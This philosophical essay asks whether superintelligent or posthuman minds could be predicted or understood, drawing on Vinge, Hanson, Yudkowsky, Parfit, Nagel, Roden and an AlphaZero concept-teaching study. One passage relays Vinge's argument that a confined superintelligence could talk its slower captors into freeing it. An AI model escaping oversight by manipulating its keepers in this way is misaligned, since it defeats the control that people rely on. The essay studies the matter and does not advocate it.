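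In 1998 Vinge said he had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity, where it means a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, adds that nothing need become infinite there, and that what lies beyond is "less knowable/predictable than before". Readers had some reason to think he meant a limit on thought, though, because he also wrote in the 1983 column that the world will "pass far beyond our understanding".

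### The 1998 exchange

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen replied, and Vinge answered them. The discussion then moved for two weeks to the mailing list of the Extropians, who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits.

In his comment, Bostrom separates three claims: that progress might become extremely rapid, that there might be superintelligence, and that the world that followed might be unpredictable. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but the first two could be true without the last. Bostrom calls unpredictability a very strong claim, because it means that nobody *can* know much about that world, not just that we don't know much yet. If it were true, we would have no reason to try for a good transition rather than a bad one, since we could not anticipate the results of any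 of our actions.

The claim that such minds are unpredictable is discouraging, which doesn't refute it but does make it easy to check whether people really believe it. Vinge did not act as though he did. In his essay, he says that we are free to set the initial conditions, even if we may not know which push is the right one. In his replies, he says that a slow transition would be much safer than a fast one, and that he hopes for a slow one. Judging one transition safer than another requires predicting something about what comes afterwards.

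Bostrom also suggests a way to make predictions. The creators of the first superintelligence can influence its values, so a forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and ask what kind of world each would produce. This works only if the creators give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom grants that they could give it other values by mistake, and he can imagine a superintelligence that wants only to turn the universe into park benches. Even if the forecaster knew that the machine valued pleasure, she might not be able to calculate which arrangement of matter contained the most pleasure.

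Hanson disputed a comparison he attributed to Vinge, that posthumans will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot understand anything abstract, not because we are several levels above them. A creature that can think abstractly and already knows a good deal about minds in general should be able to understand the general nature of a more capable one. If that required new concepts, he saw little reason to doubt that someone could explain them to us. But someone can understand in general how a grandmaster searches through possible replies and recognises patterns, and still have no idea what he will do next. Hanson's argument is therefore better evidence that we could understand posthumans than that we could predict them.

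The physicist Michael Nielsen replied to the claim about prediction by pointing out that a prediction need not be certain, and only requires us to consider some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who had followed the campaign could give him a high probability. By this standard, a future is completely unpredictable only if we have no reason to think any outcome more likely than any other, which is very hard to believe even of a world run by superintelligences.

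Other commentators worried that the word "unknowable" discouraged discussion. Hanson quoted the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg's complaint that people use it to end all inquiry, as Christians do with "It is the Will of God", and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who did so. This complaint is about how people use the claim that such minds are unknowable, and does not show that the claim is false.

Vinge answered by distinguishing a mild claim from a strong one. The mild claim is that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable, which he thought "still very credible". The strong claim is that superhumans would be unknowable. His intuition favoured this too, but he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He also found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper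 than a human, but would have extraordinarily good intuition because it drew on a vast amount of unconscious work. We could talk to such a being about its decisions, though it might be unable to say where its best ideas came from.

Yudkowsky notes that forecasters contradict the strong version of the "Event Horizon" view if they extend the trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict what 2099 will be like. The mild version would only require them to be less confident.

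In the selection of emails by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is plausible and that it would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson gave up trying to keep the debate on Vinge's idea because he thought it now amounted to saying that big changes will come when we get superhumans. That is a fair description of the mild claim, which nobody in the exchange had much reason to dispute.

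### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* gives the kind of argument Vinge said he lacked. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision a superintelligence makes. She could then make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. So nobody can predict all its decisions, even if they know what it is trying to achieve.

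The argument's weak step is inferring that anyone who can predict a mind's decisions must be as intelligent as that mind. If a grandmaster writes down each move before he plays it and shows the note to a beginner, the beginner can predict all his moves, and could even copy them in another game. She is no better at chess than before, and her play will show this once the notes stop. People might similarly predict a superintelligence's decisions because it honestly told them its plans, or because they could run a copy of it first and watch what it did. The argument works better when the forecaster has to work out each decision by her own reasoning.

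Yampolskiy's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. He claims only that we cannot precisely and consistently predict which actions a superintelligence will take. A person who predicted 999,999 of its next million decisions would not contradict him, because she would have missed one. His result leaves open whether we could predict what the actions will lead to.

### Predicting the result without the moves

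Yudkowsky argues that we can often make predictions about minds more intelligent than our own. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport in a city you have never visited. You can predict that you will end up at the airport, even though you cannot predict whether she will turn left or right at the next junction.

Chess players have put numbers on predictions of this kind. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player is rated *d* points above another, then

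expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Between equal players *d* is 0, and each can expect ½. With a lead of 400 points, the stronger player can expect 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91 points a game. With a lead of 800 he can expect 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, someone who is 800 points behind should therefore expect to score about one point, perhaps from two draws.

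A chess player can know before the first game that a much stronger opponent is likely to beat her, and still be unable to predict his next move. If she could always predict his moves, she could play at his level herself. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, were in the same position. They had good reason to expect it to play well, but they could not have worked out its moves at the board, or they could have beaten Kasparov without it.

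A player facing a stronger opponent may be unsure of his moves but knows they will help him win, so her uncertainty differs from uncertainty about how dice will fall. Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining a second opponent, who chooses his moves at random with exactly the probabilities that she gave to the strong player's moves. Suppose that at each of forty moves she can narrow the choice down to three, only one of which is good, and she thinks all three equally likely. The random player would find the good move all forty times in only one of about 12 billion billion games (3^40), while the strong player may well find it nearly every time. She is equally uncertain about each of their moves, but she should expect to lose to the strong player and has a good chance against the random one.

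Vinge makes a forecast like this when he argues that nobody could safely keep a superintelligence locked up. If you were imprisoned by captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, he says, then over some years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. He does not specify the advice, and his argument does not depend on those details.

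Superior intelligence is therefore a poor reason to think that we cannot predict what posthumans will achieve, provided that we know two things, even though it is a good reason to expect that we cannot predict how they will do it.

To predict what a more intelligent mind will achieve, we need to know its goal. Suppose someone has bribed the stronger player to lose. The Elo forecast will be badly wrong even though his rating is accurate, and his skill will help him lose convincingly. In Vinge's example, we know a prisoner would want to get out, but a machine might not mind being locked up.

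Predicting a winner from chess ratings also requires the game to stay the same. Both players know every legal move, and nothing off the board affects the result. Their ratings come from earlier games under the same rules and would be little help in predicting who would do better at poker. We have no earlier games from which to calculate a posthuman's rating. A forecaster can say that a much more capable being will probably win a contest with us, but she cannot give a probability like 0.99, and she may be wrong about what the contest is.

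### Facts that the observer lacks

A weaker player baffled by a strong move could work it out with enough time, because everything she needs is on the board. Yudkowsky's example of a harder case is a tenth-century reader who sees a complete design for an air conditioner.

The machine pumps a fluid round a loop. A compressor squeezes the vapour, which makes it hot, and a coil outside the house lets the heat escape until the vapour turns to liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into lower-pressure pipe, where it evaporates and becomes very cold. The cold fluid draws heat out of the room through a second coil. The tenth-century reader could follow the drawings and might even see how the parts fit together, but he would not expect cold air to come out. He does not know that squeezing a vapour heats it and letting it expand cools it, and he could not learn this from the drawings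 however long he studied them.

Someone who has never seen a cooling machine can still predict that it will cool a room if he knows that its designer is competent and wants a cool room. But he is worse off in two ways than a chess player facing a stronger opponent. She knows every legal move, even if she cannot tell which is best, whereas he would never have thought of this machine as a way to cool a room. She also knows that nobody can do better than win. He might have thought it impossible to cool a closed room in midsummer without ice, and so been sure that the designer would fail.

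Missing facts can therefore make a forecaster confident and wrong, which is worse than being unsure. Chess, for example, has a rule called *en passant*, which sometimes lets a pawn capture another that has just advanced two squares to stand beside it. A beginner who does not know the rule will leave a pawn where she is certain it is safe, and will think her opponent is cheating when he takes it. If posthumans know facts about nature that we do not, we may make the same kind of mistake about what they cannot do.

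The example doesn't show that any of this is beyond human grasp. The reader doesn't need a new concept, since he already knows what hot, cold and squeezing are. If someone let him feel the barrel of a bicycle pump grow warm as the air inside was compressed, he would learn half of what he was missing within a minute. So an intelligent person can read a plan in full and be unable to understand it, even when neither cognitive closure nor an unfamiliar conceptual scheme is involved.

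### When we cannot state the goal

Predicting results is much harder if we cannot say what the beings want. Suppose that posthumans want the world to be as "gloobish" as possible, a word of theirs that we can pronounce but do not understand. We can predict that the world will become very gloobish, but we could not plan for this or notice if it happened, because we could not tell a gloobish world from any other.

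Vinge touched on this problem in his reply to Nielsen. He recalled suggesting that, after the Singularity, people might attain any goal that a human can state and whose success can be measured objectively. He agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that would remain unattainable, such as sending signals faster than light. But he had followed his suggestion with the question "So, what do you do after that, Human?" If posthumans reached every goal we can state, they might move on to goals we cannot state, and a forecast based on our list of goals would then no longer apply.

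Some predictions might survive even this. Beings with very different aims may need some of the same things, such as energy, so we might foresee what they would collect without knowing why. We might also describe how their actions affect us in our own terms. Hal Finney, a programmer, defended this second possibility in the emails of 1998. He asks whether an insect's simple model of the world predicts humans in its own terms, rather than whether insects understand humans. A butterfly treats any large animal as a threat, and since some people do try to catch butterflies, its model works. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. Finney concludes that we might likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour, even if posthumans' mental life is far beyond our imagination.

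Finney's insects are a favourable sample because they are the ones that survived. The Xerces blue butterfly lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco and died out in the early 1940s, after the city had spread over most of them. An instinct for avoiding large animals could not have saved it, because the greatest danger was house building, which its model could not represent, even if that model may have been right about every person who came near. The insects that thrive beside us also got their instincts through natural selection, which took many generations and countless deaths, and humanity could not safely learn about posthumans that way.

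We could also predict what posthumans will do by observing their habits and expecting them to continue. A cat that knows nothing about jobs can learn that someone comes home at six and feeds it. But a habit is a reliable guide only while the purpose behind it calls for the same action. Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day until the day he wrings its neck. The chicken had plenty of accurate evidence about what the man did in the mornings. If it had also known why people keep chickens, it could have predicted that he would eventually kill it, though perhaps not when.

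## Which present concepts might stop applying

A concept can stop applying when a condition it presupposes no longer holds. Solar noon, for example, is the time when the Sun is highest in the sky, which presupposes that the Sun climbs and sinks each day. At the South Pole, the Sun stays at almost the same height all day, so a visitor can know exactly where it is and still have no useful answer to whether it is noon. The concepts "Sun" and "height" still work there. A forecaster who cannot say what posthumans will want can still ask which of her own concepts would fail in the way "noon" does.

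### One person, a thousand copies

The concept of a person presupposes one body, one stream of memories and no copies. Suppose Ines is a mind running on a computer and owes a bank £10,000. The operators stop her program and start 1,000 copies of it, each of which remembers signing for the loan. A month later, 900 of the copies merge into one mind that keeps all 900 sets of memories, while the other 100 keep running separately. How many people are there, who owes the money, and has anyone died?

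Nobody knows whether a human mind could be copied or combined with another. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, notes that copies would begin to differ at once, as identical twins do, and leaves open whether two minds could combine. But people can already do something similar with chatbots. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, points out that a conversation with a chatbot consists of a text and a program. Anyone can copy the text, edit it or splice it with another, and then let a program continue from the result.

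We could count the people in Ines's case in at least three ways:

| Way of counting | Alive on 2 March | Alive on 2 April | Ended by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that comes from Ines is one person | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each running mind is a person, and copying or merging ends a person | 1,000 | 101 | 901 |
| Each running mind is a person, but Ines lives on as version 1, which lives on as the merged mind | 1,000 | 101 | 899 |

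If "live on" means being the same person, we cannot say that all 900 versions live on as the merged mind. If they all did, versions 1 and 2 would both be the same person as the merged mind, and therefore as each other, although in March only one of them was learning Greek.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *The Unimportance of Identity* that none of the rows has to be right. He imagines a range of operations, each replacing a different proportion of his cells with exact duplicates. If surgeons replace none, the person who wakes up is Parfit. If they replace all of them at once, many people would say that the person who wakes up is only a replica. For the question "Is this Parfit?" to have a yes-or-no answer in every case, there would have to be a critical set of cells. Parfit would wake up if the surgeons replaced exactly those, but someone else would if they replaced a few more.

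Parfit finds it hard to believe that such a line exists. Nobody could discover it, because the person who wakes up is always exactly like him and thinks he is Parfit. Some readers may think that even the complete replica would be Parfit. For them, he describes a second range of cases, in which the new cells are less and less like his own, until at the far end the surgeons make a replica of Greta Garbo.

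Parfit concludes that in some of the middle cases "Will that person be me?" is an *empty* question, because its possible answers are different descriptions of the same course of events. If you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, you learn nothing more about them by hearing that they form a copse. Parfit thinks that a person's existence likewise consists in a body and a series of connected thoughts and experiences, so once we know all about those, we know what happened.

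The argument assumes that we have no souls. An indivisible soul would either go with the new body or not, so the question would have an answer. Parfit accepts that we might have had such souls, but sees no good evidence that we do.

Many people find his conclusion hard to accept when they imagine being the patient. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy* (2023), a set of course notes, turns this feeling into an argument. Suppose that the person who wakes up sees a white room. If it is indeterminate whether I am that person, it must be indeterminate whether I see the room, and that seems absurd. But whoever is in the room definitely sees it. It is indeterminate whether the word "I", spoken the night before, also refers to that person. This reply removes the absurdity, though the conclusion may still feel hard to accept.

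Suppose we know what every version of Ines thought and did in March and what the merged mind took from each. If Parfit is right, someone who still asks how many people have died is asking how to use the word "died". We have failed to apply one concept, but we can still describe what happened in ordinary English.

Parfit once made the stronger claim that we could describe reality completely without mentioning people. He withdrew it in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* (Parfit, 1999). When version 7 thinks "I signed for that loan", she is thinking about herself, so a full report of her thought has to mention her. He still held that some questions about identity are empty. He also imagined beings who have no concept of a person and think that thoughts occur, like showers of rain, without anyone having them. He was inclined to think that their description of the world would be no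 worse than ours, and that we could teach them our concept of a person using concepts they already had. Posthumans might therefore give up the concept of a person without becoming incomprehensible to us.

People would still need some way of talking about Ines. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) discusses a case in which each half of his brain goes into a different body. He finds it most convenient to say that there are three people, himself and the two who wake up, because it would be arbitrary to pick one of the two as him. He does not call this description true, since our concept of a person does not settle whether it is. By the same reasoning, the second row of the table is the most convenient way to talk about Ines.

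In that row, Ines ends on 1 March, but she loses little or nothing that people fear losing when they die, by the same reasoning as in Parfit's case. If only one half of his brain had survived the operation, he would have survived. When both halves survive, he is related to each of the two people exactly as he would have been to that one, and a second success can hardly make his situation as bad as death. The merger is less clearly harmless. If version 7 had decided to move to Lisbon and version 8 never to leave Porto, the merged mind could remember both decisions but carry out only one.

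The bank's question is easier, because a law could settle it. If every version owed the whole sum, the bank could claim £10 million, and if none did, anyone could escape a debt by having herself copied. A court might instead split the debt equally, so that each version owed £10. After the merger, one mind would then owe £9,000 and the other hundred would owe £1,000 between them. Similarly, when Czechoslovakia split in 1993, its two successor states divided most of its assets and debts two to one, roughly by population, without first having to establish whether either of them was the same state as Czechoslovakia.

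### Experience

The concept of experience presupposes some likeness between us and the being that has it. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, asks what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Bats are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, but they perceive the world very differently from us, finding their way by listening to the echoes of their own shrieks. A person who imagines having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic all day learns, at best, what it would be like for her to behave like a bat.

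Nagel thinks we can form only a "schematic conception" of what it is like to be a bat. We can say that sonar is a way of perceiving things in three dimensions, and that bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger, but we cannot say what these experiences are like for them. He concludes that there are facts "beyond the reach of human concepts". To anyone who doubts this, he replies that Martians might be equally unable to conceive of human experience, and we know they would be wrong to infer that there is nothing definite it is like to be human.

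A bat's experience of sonar is a better candidate for something beyond human grasp than any unnamed real number, since even a bat that spoke perfect English might be unable to convey what its sonar is like. But it is a good candidate only if knowing what an experience is like means knowing a fact. David Lewis argued that it means having abilities, such as being able to imagine the experience and recognise it. On that view, someone who cannot imagine sonar lacks an ability, like someone who cannot whistle, and is not missing any truth.

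Nagel himself allows for partial understanding. He notes that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and that someone who knew what this was like might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. He also proposes an *objective phenomenology*, a set of concepts that would describe the structure of an experience to those who cannot have it. For example, someone born blind can learn that orange looks more like red than blue does, which is part of what there is to know about seeing colours.

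We might not know whether the concept of experience applies to some beings. Shanahan imagines something whose behaviour is as complex as that of a whole human society but makes no sense to us. We cannot even think of a way to meet it in a world of shared objects. He thinks the language of consciousness has no use in such a case, so it is a mistake to say that the being may have a rich inner life or may feel no more than a brick does, and that we cannot tell which. On his map of possible minds, he therefore leaves empty the region for beings that are highly conscious and not at all like humans, and calls it the "void of inscrutability".

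His reason comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. In one example, everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. The word's use does not depend on what is in the boxes, which could contain different things or nothing. Wittgenstein thought we misunderstand "pain" if we treat it as the name of something in a private box. Children learn the word among people who wince, limp and comfort one another. Once we have described how people use the word, there is no hidden meaning left to find.

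Shanahan applies this method to strange beings. He asks how people would come to talk about such a being after living with it and studying how it works, instead of asking whether it is really conscious. If they reached an informed agreement, he thinks no further question would remain.

The method also lets Shanahan treat parts of the concept separately. He considers the chatbots of early 2024, which had no memory between conversations. They produce text in small pieces, and an operator could pause one for a year between two pieces without changing the next. People might come to speak of such a system as having experiences, yet find no use for asking how time feels to it. They can also choose what its word "I" refers to. If a chatbot writes that it is still learning, "I" must refer to something that outlasts the conversation, because the learning happens later, when the company trains a new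 model. If it denies having made a remark that the user saw in another window, "I" must refer to something confined to this conversation. Shanahan sees no need to choose one meaning for all cases.

This seems right about "I", but it is much less convincing about consciousness. Nagel's Martians could follow Shanahan's method, find us inscrutable and agree to class us with bricks, and we would still be in pain when they dissected us. A follower of Wittgenstein can reply that the Martians could see us struggle, so we would not be inscrutable. But what an observer can make sense of depends partly on her instruments. Nobody could explain how bats flew in the dark until biologists detected their ultrasonic cries around 1940. Shanahan applies his verdict only to things that are truly inscrutable, and an observer would find it hard to tell whether a strange being was truly inscrutable or just not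 understood yet.

### Value

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they say it is the best thing ever. Paul thinks you cannot assess the choice in the usual way.

People often choose by asking how good and how likely each outcome is. When deciding whether to become a vampire, you may know the probabilities, but you cannot know what being a vampire is like until you are one. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, describes this as a hole where the value of the experience would normally go. Becoming a vampire would also change what you care about, so it is unclear whether to fill the hole with the value you would give the experience now or afterwards. Paul's answer in *Transformative Experience*,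 according to a review by the philosopher Krister Bykvist (2015), is that you can choose rationally if you value finding out what the new life is like, whether it turns out good or bad.

If 98 of the 100 vampires you know are glad they changed, you will probably be glad too, and patients rely on this kind of evidence when they agree to an operation. Paul distrusts it because your friends now judge as vampires. Members of a cult may also say sincerely that joining was the best thing they ever did. Even if their testimony is good evidence that you would be glad afterwards, you still have to decide whether you should now want to become someone who is glad about that.

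Bykvist raises a different doubt, that on the face of it you can rationally *refuse* to become a vampire. Someone who thinks it wrong to farm animals for their blood has a reason to refuse that does not depend on how the blood tastes. Similarly, we could reject a posthuman future because it began with a massacre, without knowing what it would be like to live in it. Paul's problem affects judgements about how a life feels from the inside. It is worse for the first posthumans than for the would-be vampire, because they would have no friends who had already changed to ask.

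### The whole being

The philosopher David Roden asks what we could say about beings if we took nothing about them for granted. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013), the *Wide Human* is the network of humans and the things that depend on them, including farm animals, phones and toothbrushes. A *wide descendant* is anything that a technical process produces from part of this network or from another wide descendant. Under his *disconnection thesis*, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if technical change has made it stop belonging to the Wide Human, or it is a wide descendant of something that stopped belonging this way.

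This meaning of "posthuman" differs from the usual one because it does not mention ability. A population of rather stupid robots that mined their own metal and built their own successors would qualify, but a superintelligence that needed people to run its power station would not. Roden compares disconnection to a new species separating from an old one when the two stop interbreeding, which can happen without either losing some human or animal essence. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) adds that only agents count, since otherwise every shipwreck and discarded phone would be posthuman.

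How strange posthumans could be depends on what an agent is. In *bounded posthumanism*, any agent must share certain features with us. The philosopher Daryl Wennemann, for example, thinks that a true agent is a person who can reflect, give reasons and belong to a moral community. On this view, posthumans might have unusual bodies and even stranger habits, but they would be social and could probably talk. In *unbounded posthumanism*, which Roden defends, an agent need only be able to maintain itself by using its surroundings. He later doubts even that requirement.

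Roden's most extreme example is a *hyperplastic* agent, which can change any part of itself, however small, without losing the ability to make further changes. He assumes that an agent's beliefs and desires depend on its physical state, but that nobody can infer them from that state. If so, a hyperplastic agent could never work out what it would believe or want after its next change. It would have no use for the concepts of belief and desire, and we could not use them to interpret it.

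But the agent could learn from experience what it cannot infer. Doctors knew that ether stopped pain long before anyone could explain why, and a hyperplastic agent could keep a record of which changes led to which behaviour. The record would help less if the agent never made the same change twice. Roden says that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours. He uses the example to ask whether an agent could exist that we could not recognise as one, which is close to Davidson's question about thinkers. He admits that without a test for agency he also has no test for when a disconnection has happened.

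Even the idea that a life can go well or badly might not apply to such beings. In the 2013 paper, Roden suggests that some posthumans might have experiences without any sense of being someone who has them. Such a being might be unable to see itself as having a life. Liberal ethics, which values people's freedom to form and pursue their own idea of a good life, would then not apply to it.

Roden claims that we can gain substantial knowledge of posthumans only by making them or becoming them, though living alongside posthumans that somebody else made would presumably also work. He expects disconnection to be *diachronically emergent*, meaning that nobody can predict the result without letting the process run. For example, when George Boole and Gottlob Frege developed formal logic in the nineteenth century, nobody could have foreseen how it would affect the world through computers. We could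 assess posthumans properly only once they existed, so Roden concludes that we have an interest in creating them.

Roden's claim is too strong as it stands, because we can infer from his own definition that a posthuman must be able to find energy and replace worn-out parts without our help. He also says that disconnection could happen by degrees, and that some beings might be able to think both in our way and in a new one. If so, people could learn from mild cases before they faced extreme ones. The claim is more plausible for what matters most to Roden, namely what posthuman lives would be like and whether they would be worth living.

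Even if making posthumans is the surest way to learn what they would be like, that is a poor reason to make them. Eating an unknown mushroom may be the surest way to learn whether it is deadly, but if it is, the person who eats it learns too late. Roden answers that we cannot take precautions against a danger before we are close enough to identify it. A review of his book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that we may not realise we have reached that point until we have passed it.

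Roden does not claim that posthumans would be beyond human understanding. In the 2013 paper he argues that humans have no essence, so there can be no fixed set of things that a human necessarily cannot understand. This argument is too quick. Goldfish would have no essence either, yet no goldfish will ever learn chess, so lacking an essence does not rule out permanent limits on what a species can understand.

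### Fragile and sturdy concepts

"Self" and "death" look fragile because each combines several things that have nearly always gone together. When a person dies, her body stops working, her experiences end, her memories disappear and her friends lose her, all permanently. When the 900 versions of Ines merged, 900 separate streams of experience ended, but no memories disappeared. An operator could stop a version for ten years and then restart it. The more easily technology can separate the things a concept combines, the more often people will have to decide how to use the word. For a posthuman with one body that nobody could copy or repair, "death" would work as well as it does for us.

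"Copy" requires much less. It applies whenever one thing is made to match another in some respect, which is why we could use it throughout Ines's story while "person" was failing. "Energy" does not require a mind, and physicists apply it to both stars and snails. Such concepts can still change. In 1905 Albert Einstein showed that mass and energy are equivalent. Victorian engineers had not suspected this, but their calculations for steam engines remained accurate enough to use.

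The concepts more likely to keep applying are less useful for answering the questions we care about most. A forecaster might correctly predict that in 2200 a billion copies of one mind will run on 20 gigawatts, or 20 watts each, which is about what a human brain uses. She might still have no idea whether to count them as a billion people, one person or none.

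## Whether people can learn the concepts of an unfamiliar mind

Hofweber's alien, Davidson's Saturnian and the visitor who teaches the scholar of 1500 are imaginary, so a philosopher can make their lessons succeed or fail to suit the argument. Artificial intelligence allows a real test, because some programs now do certain things better than any person, and researchers can look inside them for the concepts they use and try to teach those concepts to people.

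This test is too easy for most programs. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so it would be no surprise if most of their concepts were ours. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a better candidate. It started with only the rules of chess, played against itself and became stronger than any human without seeing a human game. But people invented chess, and the game covers only a very small part of the world.

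In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes in a position, suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations and choose a move. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers as it processes a position. In one layer that the researchers studied, the list has 16,384 numbers.

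Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that each concept corresponds to a set of weights, one for each number in the list. The sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its weight, measures how strongly the concept is present.

To find the weights, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines its search had rejected. If a concept is the reason for a plan, then at every step its total should be at least as high in the chosen line as in the rejected one (or no higher, if the plan is meant to avoid something). Suppose the list had only three numbers, 5, 2 and 7 in the chosen line and 5, 6 and 3 in a rejected one. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 meet this condition, giving totals of 7 and 3, but so do weights of 0, −1 and 0, giving −2 and −6. The researchers therefore compared each chosen line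 with several rejected ones and preferred weights that were mostly zero.

A network can contain a pattern without using it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not show that the pond represents the word. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, tested whether AlphaZero uses the patterns their method finds, starting with chess themes that people already knew. When they pushed the network's internal numbers towards a theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme, so it seems to use at least some of these patterns.

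Many of the candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned much more from the concept's positions than from positions picked at random from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

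To test whether a concept was new to people, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. In the layer with 16,384 numbers, the lists of numbers for human positions varied in 7,857 independent ways and those for AlphaZero's positions in 8,269, about 5 per cent more. A concept counted as new if the researchers could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would pass both.

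The novelty filter compares games, but a plan can be missing from human games even if players understand it. Schut and colleagues note that people often choose a safer move over the best one because they are short of time and energy, and that alone might make a plan rare.

### Teaching the grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, each of whom has won a world title of some kind. They began by solving puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without any name or description of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers published the scores without saying whose they were:

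| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the average gain statistically significant but say that such a small study is only a proof of concept. The result could still be partly luck. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about once in 18 tries.

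The players may also have learned, more generally, to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that players this good already do so. A comparison group could have settled the question by studying AlphaZero's play on other concepts before trying the same final puzzles. The study included a comparison of this kind for the machine pupils but not for the grandmasters.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moves it further, to a square where a black pawn can chase it away, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The only difference is that the black pawn has moved, which weakens the defence of Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better off, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster called the idea clever. This player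 solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards.

The researchers describe this concept roughly as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's, but they warn that this description may not capture its depth. They also say that its elements were already known and that the combination was surprising. So the evidence that the players learned something is stronger than the evidence that they acquired a wholly new concept. Still, a player who can apply an idea in positions she has never seen, without a rule to follow, has learned more than the scholar who worked out interest rates on slips of paper by following a rule.

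The scores are also weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers discarded any concept they could not teach to the machine pupil, which was itself a version of AlphaZero. They may therefore have kept some concepts that no human could learn and discarded others that a human could. They also looked only for concepts that a single set of weights can capture, and AlphaZero may have others.

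### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters could learn from examples because they knew the game extremely well. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that in general people and machines will need new words to share their concepts. It gives the example of a part of a network that responded differently to positive and negative text, which researchers called a "sentiment neuron". That name encourages people to assume that the machine's concept is the same as theirs, and a new word would remind them that it may not be. A new word is also easier to use in many thoughts than a long description. For example, it is easier to form "houseboat" from "house" than from a paragraph about walls and a roof.

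The title of their paper overstates its argument. They concede that people may be able to describe any machine concept in existing words, even if the description is long and cumbersome. If so, new words would save a great deal of effort and might make some concepts practical to learn, but they would not let us think anything we could not, in principle, think without them.

Their experiments used Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word, put it in requests such as "give me a … answer", and adjusted the word's numbers until the model gave the kind of answer they wanted. They changed nothing else in the model, so it behaved as before whenever the new word was absent.

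One new word stood for variety. Someone who guesses a number from 1 to 9 at random has a 69 per cent chance of hitting the right one within ten guesses. Gemma guessed 5 or 7 so often that its chance was only about 20 per cent even after a hundred guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied. But in this experiment people taught a human concept to a machine, and our question is whether people can learn the concepts of an unfamiliar mind.

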